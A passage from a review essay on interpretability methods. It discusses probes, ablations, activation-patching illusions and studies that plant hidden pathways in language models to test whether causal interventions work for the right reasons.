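The study's title also suggests a wider gap than the study found. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the model. Judging features by their alignment alone is a mistake because it ignores how active they are. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.5 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the probe's score, whereas one with an alignment of 0.1 and a strength of 3 adds 0.3. Removing 16 features chosen using both numbers changed 17.6% of answers. Sensitivity alone was no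 better a guide than alignment, since removing the 16 most sensitive features changed only 5.4%.

Even the features that changed the answers may represent a tendency to answer "True" whatever the facts, rather than truth itself. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features turned "True" into "False" 86 times and "False" into "True" only 4 times. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Ranking features by their effect on the preference for "True" would tend to select features that represent such a tendency. All of this evidence comes from one layer of one model on one task.

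### Encoding an answer without giving it

Other recent experiments have found that a model's activity and its answer can disagree. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave language models questions whose premises contradict common sense, for instance that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained on ordinary questions recovered the answer that followed from the premises at least 96.9% of the time in every model they tested. The models' own yes-or-no answers were correct only 35% to 53% of the time. The gap persisted across models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

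Ding and Zhang then intervened on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used 30 pairs of questions that differed in the direction of cause and effect, and measured how much the model's next-word predictions differed within each pair. Removing one direction from the model's activity reduced this difference by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The direction therefore matters for distinguishing the two questions. But pushing the activity along it barely changed the answers, shifting accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

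Replacing the whole activity state did change the model's answers. For 42 questions that the model had got wrong, Ding and Zhang copied in the state from a matching common-sense question, and 57% of the answers became correct. This shows that the later stages can produce the right answer when they receive a suitable state. It is weaker evidence of how the model represents causes, because the copied state came from a layer close to the output and may already have contained the answer "yes" or "no".

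*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) looked for a double dissociation like the one in the bat's cortex. The researchers traced which features of Gemma-2-2B contributed to a probe's score for a concept and which contributed to the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to a toxicity probe reduced the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any tokens. Across four concepts, removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token in 92% to 100% of cases and left the probe's score almost unchanged.

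The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe's features lowered the truthfulness score by less than a third and changed a quarter of the tokens. In a smaller Llama model, it didn't lower the score at all. The test also covers only the next token. After a toxic quotation in a report, the next word may be "removed" whether or not the model has detected the toxicity, but detecting it could still influence what the model writes several sentences later. Palit and colleagues' result therefore shows only that the model doesn't need the features to produce the next word.

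### Spread, compensation and unnatural states

An intervention can affect more than its target, in networks as well as in brains. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food point partly the same way, so removing one would also remove 42% to 69% of the other, measured by squared length. If the model's judgement of the service then changed, we couldn't tell which of the two opinions it had relied on.

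Artificial networks can also compensate for damage. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence that normally inactive parts of a language model can take over when researchers remove another part. An intact model may therefore use a component even if removing it has no effect, just as an intact mouse seems to use its auditory cortex even though it can do without it.

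Makelov and colleagues' own subject was the opposite error, in which an intervention works even though the model doesn't use the direction that researchers changed. Their method, activation patching, runs a network on input B but replaces part of its activity with the corresponding part from input A. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, they compute

b′ = b + (v · a − v · b) v,

where a and b are the activity states for the two inputs.

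Take an invented layer with two units. The first is +1 for input A and −1 for input B, but nothing downstream reads it. The second could change the output but is 0 for both inputs. The states are a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Patching either unit alone does nothing, because the first is disconnected and the second has the same value in both states. Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between v · a and v · b is √2, so

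b′ = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second unit is now active, and the output can change as if the network had received input A. Neither input activates the unit that caused this change, but a researcher might still wrongly conclude that the diagonal represents the difference between A and B. Patching the whole layer would reveal the mistake in this example, because it would replace b with a and leave the output unchanged.

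Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models, in tasks such as identifying a name in a sentence and recalling facts. They also used the same search to find a direction that seemed genuine, and confirmed its role with further experiments. Other researchers disputed how often the illusion arises in practice.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that interventions commonly produce states outside a network's normal range. Suppose that all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The states (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both inside it, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other can give (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, 1.27 from its centre. An unnatural state can be harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about it, but it can also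 activate a pathway that the network does not normally use.

Brain experiments have the same problem. Light that drives inhibitory neurons throughout the auditory cortex at once puts the brain in a state that no sound would produce. This might partly explain why mice whose cortex is suppressed this way perform worse than mice whose cortex is injured. The problem affects Gurnee and colleagues' substitution less, because it moves the activity between averages that the model reaches while reading ordinary text. Unlike Makelov and colleagues, they also didn't choose the direction for its effect on the output.

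Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily such a search goes wrong. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could then switch off the pathways to see which interventions depended on them. In one task, the models chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When the added pathways produced visibly abnormal activity in individual units, 81% to 100% of the search's successful interventions on this task worked mainly through those pathways.

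Measuring how far an altered state lies from natural ones didn't expose these false successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than chance, because interventions that worked through hidden pathways tended to be closer to natural states than those that worked properly. Liu and Chen detected them better by restricting units later in the network to the range of activity seen in normal runs and measuring how much of the intervention's effect disappeared.

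In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this check flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions, which suggests that the illusion may be rare there. In an unmodified Qwen model, it flagged about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task, but only when the researchers barred the search from the direction the model actually uses. The low rates are reassuring only for pathways the check can detect. When Liu and Chen planted pathways in which every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, the check's AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.
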